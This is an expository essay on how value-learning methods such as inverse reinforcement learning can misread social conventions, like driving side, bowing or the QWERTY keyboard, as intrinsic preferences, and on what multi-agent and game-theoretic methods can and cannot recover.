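# Mistaking Conventions for Preferences When AI Learns Values from Social Behavior

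## Conventions, norms, preferences and learning from behavior

Drivers keep to the right in the United States and to the left in the United Kingdom. Few of them care about the side for its own sake. They keep to it because other drivers do, and would switch if the others switched. A convention is a regularity like this one, which members of a group follow because they expect the others to, and a different regularity would have served about as well. Philosophers often cite money and language as other examples. Traders took gold in payment because they expected other traders to accept it from them, and English speakers use the word "cow" to mean cows because they expect one another to use it that way.

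The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) credits the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume with the first systematic analysis of convention. His example was two men rowing a boat who fall into a common stroke without agreeing to. Convention now matters to AI researchers too, because many AI systems learn about people from records of what people do.

### Coordination games

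Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It treats the driving case as a coordination game, in which each person does best by matching the others, so several stable outcomes are possible. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, meet every day on a narrow road. Passing safely is worth 1 to each of them and a collision is worth 0. Each cell of the table lists Ann's payoff first, then Ben's.

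| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior from which no one gains by departing alone. When both drivers keep right, Ann's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if she alone switches to the left, and the same holds for Ben, so neither has a reason to switch. Both keeping left is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either driver would gain 1 by switching alone. The game therefore has two stable equilibria, and the payoffs favor neither.

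The same reasoning applies to a whole country. If a share *p* of the other drivers keep right, then keeping right is worth *p* on average and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*, so a driver should keep right whenever *p* is above one half. At exactly one half, the choice makes no difference. Everyone tossing a coin is therefore a third equilibrium, but an unstable one, because a few extra drivers on one side give everyone else a reason to join them.

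A coordination game can keep this structure even when people care which outcome they get. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), imagined two people who want to meet at one of three places. Meeting is worth 1.5 to each of them at one place, 1.2 at another and 1 at the last. All three meetings are equilibria. If the pair are in the habit of meeting at the place worth 1, they will keep meeting there although both would rather meet elsewhere, because whoever goes alone to the best place gets only 0.5. Interests can also conflict. One diner may prefer Luigi's and the other Fabio's, but eating together at either restaurant is still an equilibrium as long as each would rather eat together at the other's favorite than alone at their own.

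Equilibrium selection is the process, often historical accident, by which a group ends up in one equilibrium rather than another. A group can settle on an equilibrium through explicit agreement or through precedent, when people repeat what worked last time. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), added focal points, options that stand out enough for each person to expect the others to pick them. He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City without communicating beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library would have worked equally well, but the station was already known as a meeting place. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri objects, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), that a focal point works only if the players describe their situation in the same way and know that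 they do, and that game theory does not explain how they come to know this.

### Lewis's account of convention

Lewis wanted to explain how language could rest on convention when nobody ever sat down to agree on it, and could not have done so without a language to agree in. His answer was that a convention needs no agreement, only a certain arrangement of behavior, expectations and preferences. A regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when:

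- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would likewise prefer general conformity to some other regularity, incompatible with the present one, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

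All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later replaced "everyone" with "almost everyone", so that one driver on the wrong side of the road does not end the convention.

The condition that people prefer everyone to conform is stronger than equilibrium. A driver on the right wants to stay there, and she also wants oncoming cars to stay on their right. The condition that another regularity could have served instead makes conventions arbitrary. Americans could have kept left, and if they had, each of them would now prefer that the rest kept left.

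According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's theory is arguably still the standard view in philosophy, though critics have attacked nearly every clause of it. Margaret Gilbert objected that a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few members still send them, which Lewis has to deny. Tyler Burge objected to the requirement that people know of an alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. He argued that its members still speak by convention, because they could have learned a different language with about the same effort. If Burge is right, people can follow a convention while sincerely believing that there is no alternative, and asking them would not reveal the convention.

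Other philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line between conventional and non-conventional arrangements. Cailin O'Connor measures arbitrariness by how likely a group was to arrive at the arrangement it has, and concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. On such a scale, the side of the road people drive on is highly conventional, while arrangements that most groups would have reached anyway are only slightly so.

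### Four sources of the same behavior

A visitor who sees everyone in a town doing the same thing cannot tell from that alone why they do it. There are at least four possible explanations.

A widely shared intrinsic preference is one that many people hold regardless of what others do. For example, nearly everyone outdoors in a Pittsburgh winter wears a coat. Each person wears one because of the cold and would keep it on even if everyone else in the city went without.

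People also follow conventions. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, gives the example of putting the fork to the left of the plate. A host who does this need not like forks on the left. The host has a conditional preference, which is a preference for doing something provided that others do it or expect it. In a country where people put the fork on the right, the host would do the same.

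The town may also have a social norm, a shared standard of acceptable behavior that a group usually backs with disapproval or punishment. Someone cutting a cake for friends may well want the biggest slice, but cuts equal ones because the others expect it and would object otherwise. Their objection would be a sanction, which is any response that penalizes someone for breaking a norm, from a frown to exclusion. Groups also enforce some rules even though following them gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Some researchers call these silly rules.

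In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri describes brushing one's teeth in the morning as a collective habit, one she would keep up whether or not she expected others to. She also counts wearing a winter coat as a habit, since it doesn't depend on what others do either. But people stop wearing coats when the weather turns warm, whereas a habit continues through repetition and can outlast the reason it started. Some habits may be closer to conventions than they seem. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can have conventions, arbitrary patterns that coordinate past and future selves. Always hanging one's keys on the same hook seems to fit, since any hook would do as long as the person later looks for them there.

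People can do the same thing for different reasons. A religious man may wear a skullcap as a sign of his compact with God, and would wear it even if nobody else did, so Bicchieri argues that it is not a convention for him. Another man may wear one because everyone around him does. Dress codes also differ between groups. Casual Friday in an office is a fashion that anyone may ignore, while a teenage gang can treat its colors as a mark of loyalty and punish members who don't wear them.

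### How a norm differs from a convention

Bicchieri's account is useful here because it defines norms by what people prefer and expect rather than by their visible behavior. In *The Rules We Live By*, a rule for some type of situation is a social norm in a population when enough members both know that the rule exists and applies, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must believe that enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that others may punish them for breaking the rule. Others comply because they want to please, or because they accept that the expectation is reasonable.

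A convention requires only the empirical expectation. A driver who believes that the others keep right will do the same out of self-interest. A norm requires more, because it governs situations in which people could all gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0. Defecting yields one unit more whatever the other player does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

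If a norm of cooperation exists and both players hold the expectations that go with it, each player's ranking of the outcomes changes. Mutual cooperation now comes first, then mutual defection, then defecting on a cooperator, and cooperating alone comes last. With this ranking, neither player gains by departing alone from mutual cooperation or from mutual defection, so the norm has turned a dilemma into a coordination game with two equilibria. A convention, by contrast, solves a problem that was a coordination game from the start.

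Conventions and norms also differ in who is harmed by a breach. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands looks odd but harms only himself, so others have little reason to punish him, whereas someone who defects on a cooperator harms the cooperator. Bicchieri admits that real cases blur this boundary, and driving is one of them. Which side of the road to use is purely a convention, but a driver who ignores it endangers other people, so they blame him and the police can fine him. A convention tends to become a norm when breaking it hurts bystanders. Lewis similarly expected that people would tend to reproach or distrust a neighbor who acts against everyone's preferences, including his own. Gilbert replied that a convention's tendency to acquire normative force does not make that force part of what a convention is.

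Unlike a convention, a norm can also exist when hardly anyone follows it. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who still recognized a duty to return favors. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help, and hunted alone and secretly to avoid having to share the catch. An observer who counted favors would have found few and might have missed the norm that explained the secrecy.

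The opposite case is a norm that everyone follows but most people dislike. Bicchieri describes a community in which many women find the veil unpleasant, but each believes that the others wear it out of conviction and expect her to wear it too. Everyone complies, and each of these women takes this as evidence that she is alone in her doubts. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Bicchieri offers her definitions as a reconstruction of what would make sense of people's behavior, since most people follow norms and conventions without thinking about these conditions. The preferences are dispositions that may become apparent only when an expectation fails. She suggests asking a habitually truthful person whether he would go on telling the truth if he found that everyone lies. If he would not, his preference for honesty was conditional all along, though he may never have noticed.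 Excuses are a rougher guide to whether a preference is conditional. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "my fellow soldiers did it too" does not excuse an atrocity, which is why Bicchieri treats moral rules as unconditional.

### Learning what people want from what they do

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can from a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions that represents what an agent wants in a model. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from behavior. It starts with a record of the situations a person was in and the actions the person took, and assumes that those actions roughly maximize some reward. It then tries candidate reward functions, predicts how someone maximizing each one would behave, and keeps a candidate whose predictions are close to the record. Many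 versions allow for mistakes by assuming that a person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a commuter pays a toll every morning to save ten minutes, IRL would infer a reward function in which ten minutes outweigh the toll. Behavior alone rarely determines the reward function. If the only requirement is that the person's actions be optimal, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any record, because it makes every action equally good. Every IRL method therefore adds assumptions to choose among the candidates.

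Basic IRL models one person acting in an environment; multi-agent IRL extends it to several people by assuming that their joint behavior is an equilibrium. The method appeals to people who want AI systems to act on human values because nobody knows how to write those values down in full. A programmer who specifies a goal by hand will leave something out, and a capable system may then sacrifice whatever is missing to achieve the goal as written. Behavior reflects many concerns that people never think to state, and there is plenty of it to learn from.

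Language models also learn from records of social behavior. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a large body of text, much of it about what people do, recommend and condemn. They then commonly ask people to rate or compare the model's answers, fit a reward function to those judgments, and train the model to give answers that score well on it. Learning from text and ratings raises the same question as IRL, which is whether a system can distinguish people's preferences from conventions they have merely settled on.

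## How a convention comes to be read as a preference

Suppose an AI system has to learn what the drivers in an American town want, and its only evidence is a log of which side of the road they use. The drivers keep right 99 percent of the time. The other 1 percent comes from tourists, people steering around a parked truck, and mistakes.

The system uses the simplest kind of IRL, which treats each driver as someone choosing alone between two options. Keeping left has a reward of 0 and keeping right has an unknown reward *r*. With β, the measure of how reliably drivers pick the better option, set to 1, the chance that a driver keeps right is

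P(right) = e^r / (e^r + 1).

The system finds the value of *r* that makes this chance 0.99. That requires e^r = 0.99/0.01 = 99, so *r* = ln 99, or about 4.6. With a reward of 1, drivers would keep right only 73 percent of the time, so 4.6 represents a strong preference. The system records that the typical driver intrinsically prefers the right side of the road.

The arithmetic is correct, and the fitted model predicts the next day's traffic well. The error is the earlier assumption that a driver's reward depends only on the side that driver takes. Drivers prefer the right only if others keep to it. The model cannot represent a conditional preference, so fitting it puts the whole effect into *r*.

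### Why more observations do not help

With 1,000 observed trips, the 95 percent confidence interval for *r* runs from about 4.0 to 5.2. With a million, it narrows to between 4.58 and 4.61. The extra data makes the system much more confident in its answer, but both intervals assume the model is right, so they leave out any uncertainty about the model itself.

All million trips took place among drivers who nearly all kept right. A driver who prefers the right side would produce the same log as one who follows the majority to either side. Distinguishing the two would require trips among people who keep left, and even a longer log from this town would contain none. With a log from elsewhere, the model still could not distinguish them unless it had a variable for what the other drivers do.

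### Four wrong conclusions

The system's mistake is harmless as long as it only predicts traffic in the same town, but it becomes a problem when the system uses *r* to decide what would be good for people in some other situation.

Suppose a driver is alone on her own ranch, on a track wide enough for two cars, and the system has learned from toll records that a dollar is worth one unit on the same scale as *r*. It then infers that she would pay up to $4.60 a trip to stay on the right. If the right side were muddy and driving there cost her $2 in cleaning, the system would predict that she uses it anyway 93 percent of the time. In fact, although she might drift to the right out of habit, she would not pay to stay there, so she would take the dry left side.

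The same model gives *r* = −4.6 when fitted to a British town where 99 percent of drivers keep left. The system would infer that British and American drivers have opposite preferences, 9.2 units apart, although both groups want to drive on the side that everyone else uses. Pooling equal numbers of trips from the two towns would give an estimate of 0, and the model would predict that drivers in both places choose left or right with equal probability.

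Suppose the American government considers switching the whole country to driving on the left. The system would count a permanent loss of 4.6 for every driver on every trip. The actual losses would come mostly during the changeover, from paying for new signs and retraining and from accidents while people adjust. Once the new habit was established (Sweden made a similar switch in 1967), keeping left would be worth as much to drivers as keeping right had been.

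Finally, planners laying out a new settlement might ask the system which side of the road residents should drive on. It would recommend the right, because it has inferred that people prefer it. If the settlement has no links to anywhere else, the advice does no harm, since either side would work. If its only road leads to a country that drives on the left, the advice is bad, and the system would still be very confident in it.

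### Gestures of respect

If a system concluded that Americans drive on the right because they like that side of the road, a human reviewer would probably catch the error, since few people would believe it. Errors about etiquette are harder to catch because people do care about something close to what the system records.

Imagine a workplace where employees want to show respect to senior colleagues, and the convention is to do so by bowing. Suppose an employee values showing respect at 5 and the effort of bowing at −1, so each bow has a net value of 4 to her. A model that learns from watching her, but has no variable for how other people interpret a bow, assigns the 4 to the bow itself and infers that she likes bowing.

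If she moves to an office where people shake hands and nobody takes a bow as a sign of respect, she still loses 1 by bowing and gains nothing. A bow is now worth −1 to her, so the system's estimate has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. An assistant that tried to please her by finding her more occasions to bow would give her something she would rather avoid.

Describing the situation in more detail does not remove the error. She bows only when a senior colleague is in the room, so the system could assign reward to bowing only in that situation. It would then stop predicting bows in empty rooms but still predict them in the office where people shake hands, because that office has senior colleagues too.

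Senior colleagues may take offense at someone who doesn't bow, so even an employee who feels no respect for them has a reason to bow. But some people do come to value a gesture for its own sake, like a religious man who would wear his skullcap even if nobody else did. Inferring that someone values a gesture is therefore sometimes correct, and a system that never did so would mistake some preferences for conventions.

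### Technical standards and the QWERTY keyboard

A technical standard can be better or worse at its job, so its popularity may reflect merit. The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known case. Most people who type in English use it, so a single-agent model would infer that they like the design. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether the design merits its popularity.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington, an arms maker, took over the manufacturing rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only slightly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival firms went on to offer other layouts. One, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

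According to David, touch typing made QWERTY the standard. It arrived in the late 1880s, and people learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in offices. Retraining typists was expensive and changing the keys on a machine was cheap, so makers adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

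David also sketched a model in which typewriter buyers had no inherent preference among keyboards and cared only about which layouts the available typists knew. Typists had differing preferences but also considered which machines were in use. If typists choose layouts one after another in random order, each choice of QWERTY makes the next one more likely. David compared this to drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back along with another of the same color. When the advantage of being common grows without limit, one color's share is certain to approach 100 percent, though nobody can say beforehand which color it will be. Someone who observed the end of this process would see nearly every buyer choosing QWERTY and would infer that buyers strongly liked it, though David had assumed they had no inherent preference.

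David went further and said the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". He cited U.S. Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard and recovered the cost of the training within ten days of returning to full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak, and that it was about as good as any alternative. Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, describes their long search for the Navy report, which they found with an organization of Dvorak supporters. In the report, 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 typists who got extra training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But for the Dvorak group the Navy compared the first test with the last, while for the QWERTY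 group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. They also cited a report that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard and was then a naval officer, had run the experiment himself.

Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the U.S. General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. After that they improved more slowly than ten typists of matched skill who practiced on QWERTY. This is good evidence against retraining existing typists, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, because all the typists already knew QWERTY.

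Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *How bad is QWERTY really*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, concludes with 80 percent confidence that QWERTY is somewhat slower than Dvorak or the newer Colemak layout, but that most people type too little for switching to be worthwhile. The review also warns that economists wrote much of this literature to settle whether markets are efficient, which is a reason for some suspicion.

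Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, deny that the QWERTY layout was an accident. An early Remington jammed when a typist struck two neighboring typebars in quick succession. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which is about 145,000 words long, they count 146 places where two consecutive letters would have been on neighboring typebars with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 with Dvorak. If they are right, Sholes's layout was an excellent solution to typebar jams, a problem computer keyboards don't have.

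David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, argued that the debate over quality had missed his point, which was that history can select one of several stable outcomes, whether or not that outcome is worse than the others. He also thought the burden of proof lay with those who claimed the market had found the best design, since economic theory does not guarantee this when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

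David's separation of the two questions matters most for a system learning from behavior. If he is also right that QWERTY is worse than an alternative, typists are like the friends in Lewis's example who keep meeting at the worst of three places, and near-universal use hides a better option. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that QWERTY is about as good as the alternatives, it fits the definition of a convention more closely, because another layout would have served about as well. Either way, compatibility would keep people on QWERTY even if they had no preference for its design.

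Liebowitz and Margolis would add that QWERTY beat real competitors, so its success is some evidence of quality. They also point out that few people reprogram their computer keyboards, although anyone can now do so with little expense or effort beyond retraining. But compatibility still matters to individuals. One commenter on the LessWrong review switched to Dvorak, regained his old speed within six months and never got any faster. He went back to QWERTY because other people's computers were not set up for Dvorak. A log of his typing would show him trying both layouts and choosing QWERTY, which looks like a considered preference for the design.

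### A simulation in which the preferences are known

Nobody can look up what typists would prefer if compatibility did not matter. In a simulation, researchers can set the preferences beforehand and then observe the behavior. Köster, McKee and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020).

Their 24 agents share a grid with 685 berry plants in five colors. An agent earns 2 for eating a berry of its favorite color and 1 for eating any other. It can replant an unripe berry in any color, and it can zap another agent out of the game for a while. Berries ripen much faster when there are more berries of the same color, so everyone eats much more when one color fills the field. Each agent earns the most if that color is its own favorite, but any single color is better for everyone than an even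 mixture. The agents begin with no knowledge of the game and learn by trial and error from their own rewards, without planning ahead.

In one experiment the field started out entirely yellow, and the agents belonged to four equal groups with different favorite colors. They learned to leave the field alone, eating at the maximum rate without planting or zapping. The researchers also put 24 agents that all preferred red into the yellow field. They report, without showing the data, that these agents did not turn the field red or try very hard to.

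All 24 agents would have been better off in a red field, but no single agent gained by starting to plant red. To see why, suppose that the harvest from a color rises with the square of its share of the field, and that one agent can turn a tenth of the field red. The red harvest would be 1 percent of a full field's, and the yellow harvest would fall from 100 percent to 81 percent. A red berry would have to be worth 19 times as much as a yellow one to make up for the loss, but in the simulation it was worth only twice as much. Köster and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

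An observer who saw only behavior would see 24 agents eating nothing but yellow berries and infer that they all like yellow best, which is false of every agent. A more careful observer would give the eating less weight because the field offers no other color. But this observer would also see that any agent could plant red and hardly any do, and would probably conclude, again wrongly about every agent, that they don't care for red.

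Another experiment began with an even mixture of colors. Eleven agents preferred red, and the other thirteen belonged to groups of five, four and four that preferred blue, green or yellow. Each group planted its own color at first, but the blue group later learned to plant red, and then the yellow group did too. Eight or nine agents were now helping to spread a color that was not their favorite, and an observer who arrived late would count them as preferring red.

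Köster and colleagues measure how conventional an outcome is by comparing the actual mix of colors with the mix they would expect if every agent pursued only its own taste. Here that would be 46 percent red, 21 percent for the group of five, and 17 percent for each group of four. They can calculate this baseline only because they assigned the tastes, so it isn't available to someone trying to infer tastes from behavior.

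With four equal groups, the researchers made one color brighter than the rest, and whichever color they brightened became dominant. Agents earned nothing extra for brightness, so a learner would have recorded a shared taste when the color had won because it stood out on the screen, much like a Schelling focal point. When the researchers gave agents the same reward for every color, the agents still concentrated their planting on fewer colors. This is the closest parallel to driving, because the behavior shows a pattern with no taste behind it.

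These agents are small neural networks in a game built to reward conformity, so the results don't show how often human groups settle on something that most members would not have chosen. They do show that the error needs no unusual conditions, since agents that simply learn from their own rewards can produce behavior that consistently suggests the wrong preference.

### How this differs from other failures of IRL

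Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discuss IRL with a misspecified model, meaning one that excludes the true description of the person. IRL then selects whichever wrong description predicts best, and the resulting reward function can be far from the person's values.

They describe three things that a model can get wrong. The first is which actions are open to the person. If the system believes that someone could have done something that was impossible for them, it may infer that they value not doing it. The second is what the person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a system that assumes they knew infers that they wanted a walk and not a drink. The third is the person's long-term plans, which a short record may not reveal.

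Steinhardt and Evans also tested what happens when a model is wrong about how people reason. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. After six days, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random slips becomes very confident that she doesn't care about the task. Adding a variable for how heavily Alice discounts the future lets the model allow for procrastination, and it then never becomes that confident.

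In the café and Alice examples, the missing variable is a fact about one person. With conventions, it is other people's behavior. Steinhardt and Evans don't include this among their three sources of error, though they say there are probably others. This makes the error harder to notice, because the usual warning sign, a wrong prediction, is missing. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that decides the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the first 99 days correctly but fails on day 100. For drivers in a single town, however, a model in which they prefer the right side always predicts their choices exactly as well as a model in which they follow one another.

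Longer records don't solve this either. Steinhardt and Evans point out that companies mostly have short snapshots of many people, and that following the same people over time would reveal more about their plans. But if a driver never leaves a town where everyone drives on the right, a lifetime's record contains no more information about driving on the left than a single afternoon's.

Averaging over many people also doesn't help when a convention shapes their behavior. If one person misjudges a café's closing time and another doesn't, the records of their behavior disagree, which is a sign that the system's model is missing something. A convention pushes everyone's behavior in the same direction, so the records agree, and a system looking for shared values treats that agreement as very strong evidence of one.

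## The view that a model of the whole game is enough

All four wrong conclusions about drivers came from modeling each driver as someone choosing alone. The obvious remedy is to model the whole game, letting each person's reward depend on everyone's actions. On this view, a driver who keeps right has ordinary preferences, such as arriving unhurt, and expectations about what other drivers will do, and the two together fully explain her behavior. Lewis defined convention in much the same terms. A system that models the game this way can represent a conditional preference as easily as any other kind, so it doesn't need to sort behavior into conventions and values.

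The methods come from multi-agent IRL and from inverse game theory, which works on the same problem for games economists study, such as auctions and pricing. Researchers in both fields look for payoffs that would make the whole observed pattern stable.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a driver gains *c* when they and the oncoming driver both keep right or both keep left, and gains *t* from keeping right whatever the other driver does. Then *c* measures a conditional preference and *t* an intrinsic one. If a share *q* of drivers keep right, a driver who also keeps right gains *cq* + *t* on average, and one who keeps left gains *c*(1 − *q*). The advantage of keeping right is therefore *c*(2*q* − 1) + *t*.

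Drivers make mistakes according to the same rule as before, which economists call logit choice. Under it, the advantage of an option equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a person takes it. Every driver faces the same choice, so those odds are *q* to 1 − *q*, and

*c*(2*q* − 1) + *t* = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

This equilibrium condition means that when a share *q* of drivers keep right, each driver has just enough reason to keep right with probability *q*. The one-person model is the special case in which *c* is 0 and *t* corresponds to *r*.

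In the American town *q* is 0.99, so the equation becomes 0.98*c* + *t* = 4.60. It has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions, including these:

| *c* (matching) | *t* (being on the right) | What drivers want | If everyone moved to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.69 | 0 | Only to match | They would stay there, equally well off |
| 0 | 4.60 | Only to be on the right | They would drift back to the right |
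| 6 | −1.28 | To match, preferably on the left | They would stay there, better off |

All three rows fit the log equally well. The top row describes a pure convention and the middle row a pure taste. In the bottom row, the drivers are stuck with a convention they would rather reverse, since a trip is worth 4.72 to each driver when everyone keeps right and would be worth 6 if everyone kept left.

The last column comes from looking for other values of *q* that solve the same equation. With *c* = 4.69 and *t* = 0, the equation also holds at *q* = 0.01 and at 0.5, which is unstable. With *c* = 0, it holds only at 0.99. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) studied logit models in which people want to conform, and found that several equilibria exist once the influence of other people's behavior exceeds a threshold. In the driving equation with *t* = 0, the threshold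 is *c* = 2.

Modeling the whole game does not by itself show that driving on the right is a convention. The learner goes from being confident in one wrong answer to considering a range of answers that includes the correct one.

A learning algorithm that must return a single answer needs a rule for choosing from this range, and that rule determines how much of the behavior counts as taste. A common rule in statistics is to choose the values with the smallest sum of squares. Here it gives *c* = 2.30 and *t* = 2.34, which seems to show that drivers care about matching and about the right side almost equally, but every other split in the range fits the log equally well.

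Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, estimate the entire set of payoffs that fit the observed play rather than choose one. The user can then narrow the set with whatever else is known about the game. For the drivers, that set would contain every pair on the line 0.98*c* + *t* = 4.60. This is less useful than a single answer, but it correctly shows how little we can learn about the drivers' payoffs from one town's traffic.

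### A second town

Suppose the system also has a log from a British town where *q* is 0.01, and assumes that British and American drivers have the same payoffs. The second log gives −0.98*c* + *t* = −4.60. Adding the two equations gives *t* = 0, so *c* = 4.69. The system can then infer that neither group prefers one side of the road for its own sake.

The calculation also works if the two towns are not mirror images. If 5 percent of drivers in the second town keep right, its equation is −0.9*c* + *t* = −2.94. Together the two equations give *c* of about 4.0 and *t* of about 0.66, so drivers would care mostly about matching each other and slightly prefer the right.

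These results assume that the two groups have the same payoffs. Without that assumption, the system could just as well infer, as the one-person model did, that Americans have a taste for the right worth 4.60, that the British have a taste for the left worth 4.60, and that neither group cares about matching. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, make the assumption explicit in their study of firms that compete in several settings, and say that without it "each measurement would be a separate game". The assumption is easy to accept for roads but harder to accept for bowing or dress, because people who grow up with a custom may come to value it, and then two groups with different customs would have different payoffs.

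The groups must also be equally error-prone. In the example with 5 percent, the drivers in the second town could have no taste for either side and be about 70 percent as reliable as the Americans at picking the better option. This would also fit both logs perfectly. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses the general problem, where the researcher knows neither the payoffs nor how reliably people pursue them. Doubling every payoff and halving reliability leaves behavior unchanged, so behavior alone doesn't determine the scale of *c* and *t*. The figures here are in units of the drivers' noise.

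Suppose instead that the second town also keeps right, but with 98 percent of drivers doing so. The two equations still have exactly one solution, now *c* = 35 and *t* = −30. Taken literally, these values mean that drivers strongly prefer the left and are extremely averse to a mismatch. A few extra tourists are a more likely cause of the difference between the towns.

Liu and Lin warn that data may barely constrain payoffs even when the payoffs are determined in principle. In their model, a firm decides whether to enter a market that a rival may also enter, and a payoff that depends on the rival can look the same as one that does not. Records from settings where the rival behaves differently can separate the two, but their value shrinks quickly as the rival's behavior varies less across settings. With a tenth of the variation, a researcher needs about a hundred times as much data, even in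 the simplest case.

They illustrate this with U.S. airlines. On the routes where both American and Southwest appear, Southwest was active 95.4 percent of the time, much as nearly every driver in the town keeps right. For the best-measured payoff difference that depended on the rival, the range of plausible values was 52.7 units wide, although the behavior itself varied by only 8.9. Narrowing that range to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

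### What multi-agent methods can recover

Multi-agent IRL turns equilibrium into a list of conditions on payoffs. Each person's action must be worth at least as much to them as any other action they could have taken, with everyone else's behavior held fixed. Any reward functions that meet all the conditions are candidates.

In a coordination game, these conditions rule out very little. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the example of two hunters who can go for a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. If an observer sees both go for the stag, the conditions require only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hares while the other hunts the stag. They put no limit on what a hunter gets when the other goes for hares, so the hunters could be playing a game in which going for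 the stag is best whatever the partner does. Similarly, seeing Ann and Ben both keep right shows only that Ann does at least as well on the right as on the left while Ben keeps right. That would be true if she had a taste for the right or if she were completely indifferent.

Noisy behavior is more informative, because how often people slip indicates how bad a slip is for them. But Freihaut and Ramponi show that even noisy behavior determines only the value of each action averaged over what other people usually do. The driving equation is a small example, since the log determines the sum 0.98*c* + *t* but not *c* or *t* separately.

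They also show that a researcher can recover rewards up to a constant by assuming that the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, and that each reward is the sum of one term for a player's own action and one for the other player's. The second assumption rules out conventions, because it means the advantage of keeping right never depends on where the other driver is. This amounts to setting *c* to 0, so the system would again report a taste of 4.60.

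Freihaut and Ramponi turn to noisy play partly because they hold that it guarantees a single equilibrium. The driving equation is a counterexample, since it has three solutions when *c* = 4.69 and *t* = 0, as Brock and Durlauf's work would suggest. A system that assumed each set of payoffs had only one equilibrium would have to conclude, from the fact that British and American drivers use different sides of the road, that their payoffs differ, even if they want the same thing.

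Recent work looks for ways to gather more informative data. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that in some games, observing one fixed pattern of play cannot reveal a reward good enough to act on, however long the record. In their model, observing a person who chooses among *n* actions gives *n* − 1 equations. A driver choosing between two sides of the road therefore gives only one, which is too few to determine both *c* and *t*.

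Their solution is for the learner to take part in the game. It commits to a way of behaving, observes how the other player responds, and picks its next move to reveal as much as possible. They tested this on a simulated wildlife reserve, where rangers vary their patrols to learn what poachers are after. The loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks with the square root of the number of interactions, so four times as many interactions roughly halve it. The equivalent experiment for driving, which nobody could run on a public road, would make drivers expect oncoming cars on either side with equal probability. Matching would then favor neither side, and any remaining lean to the right would be *t*.

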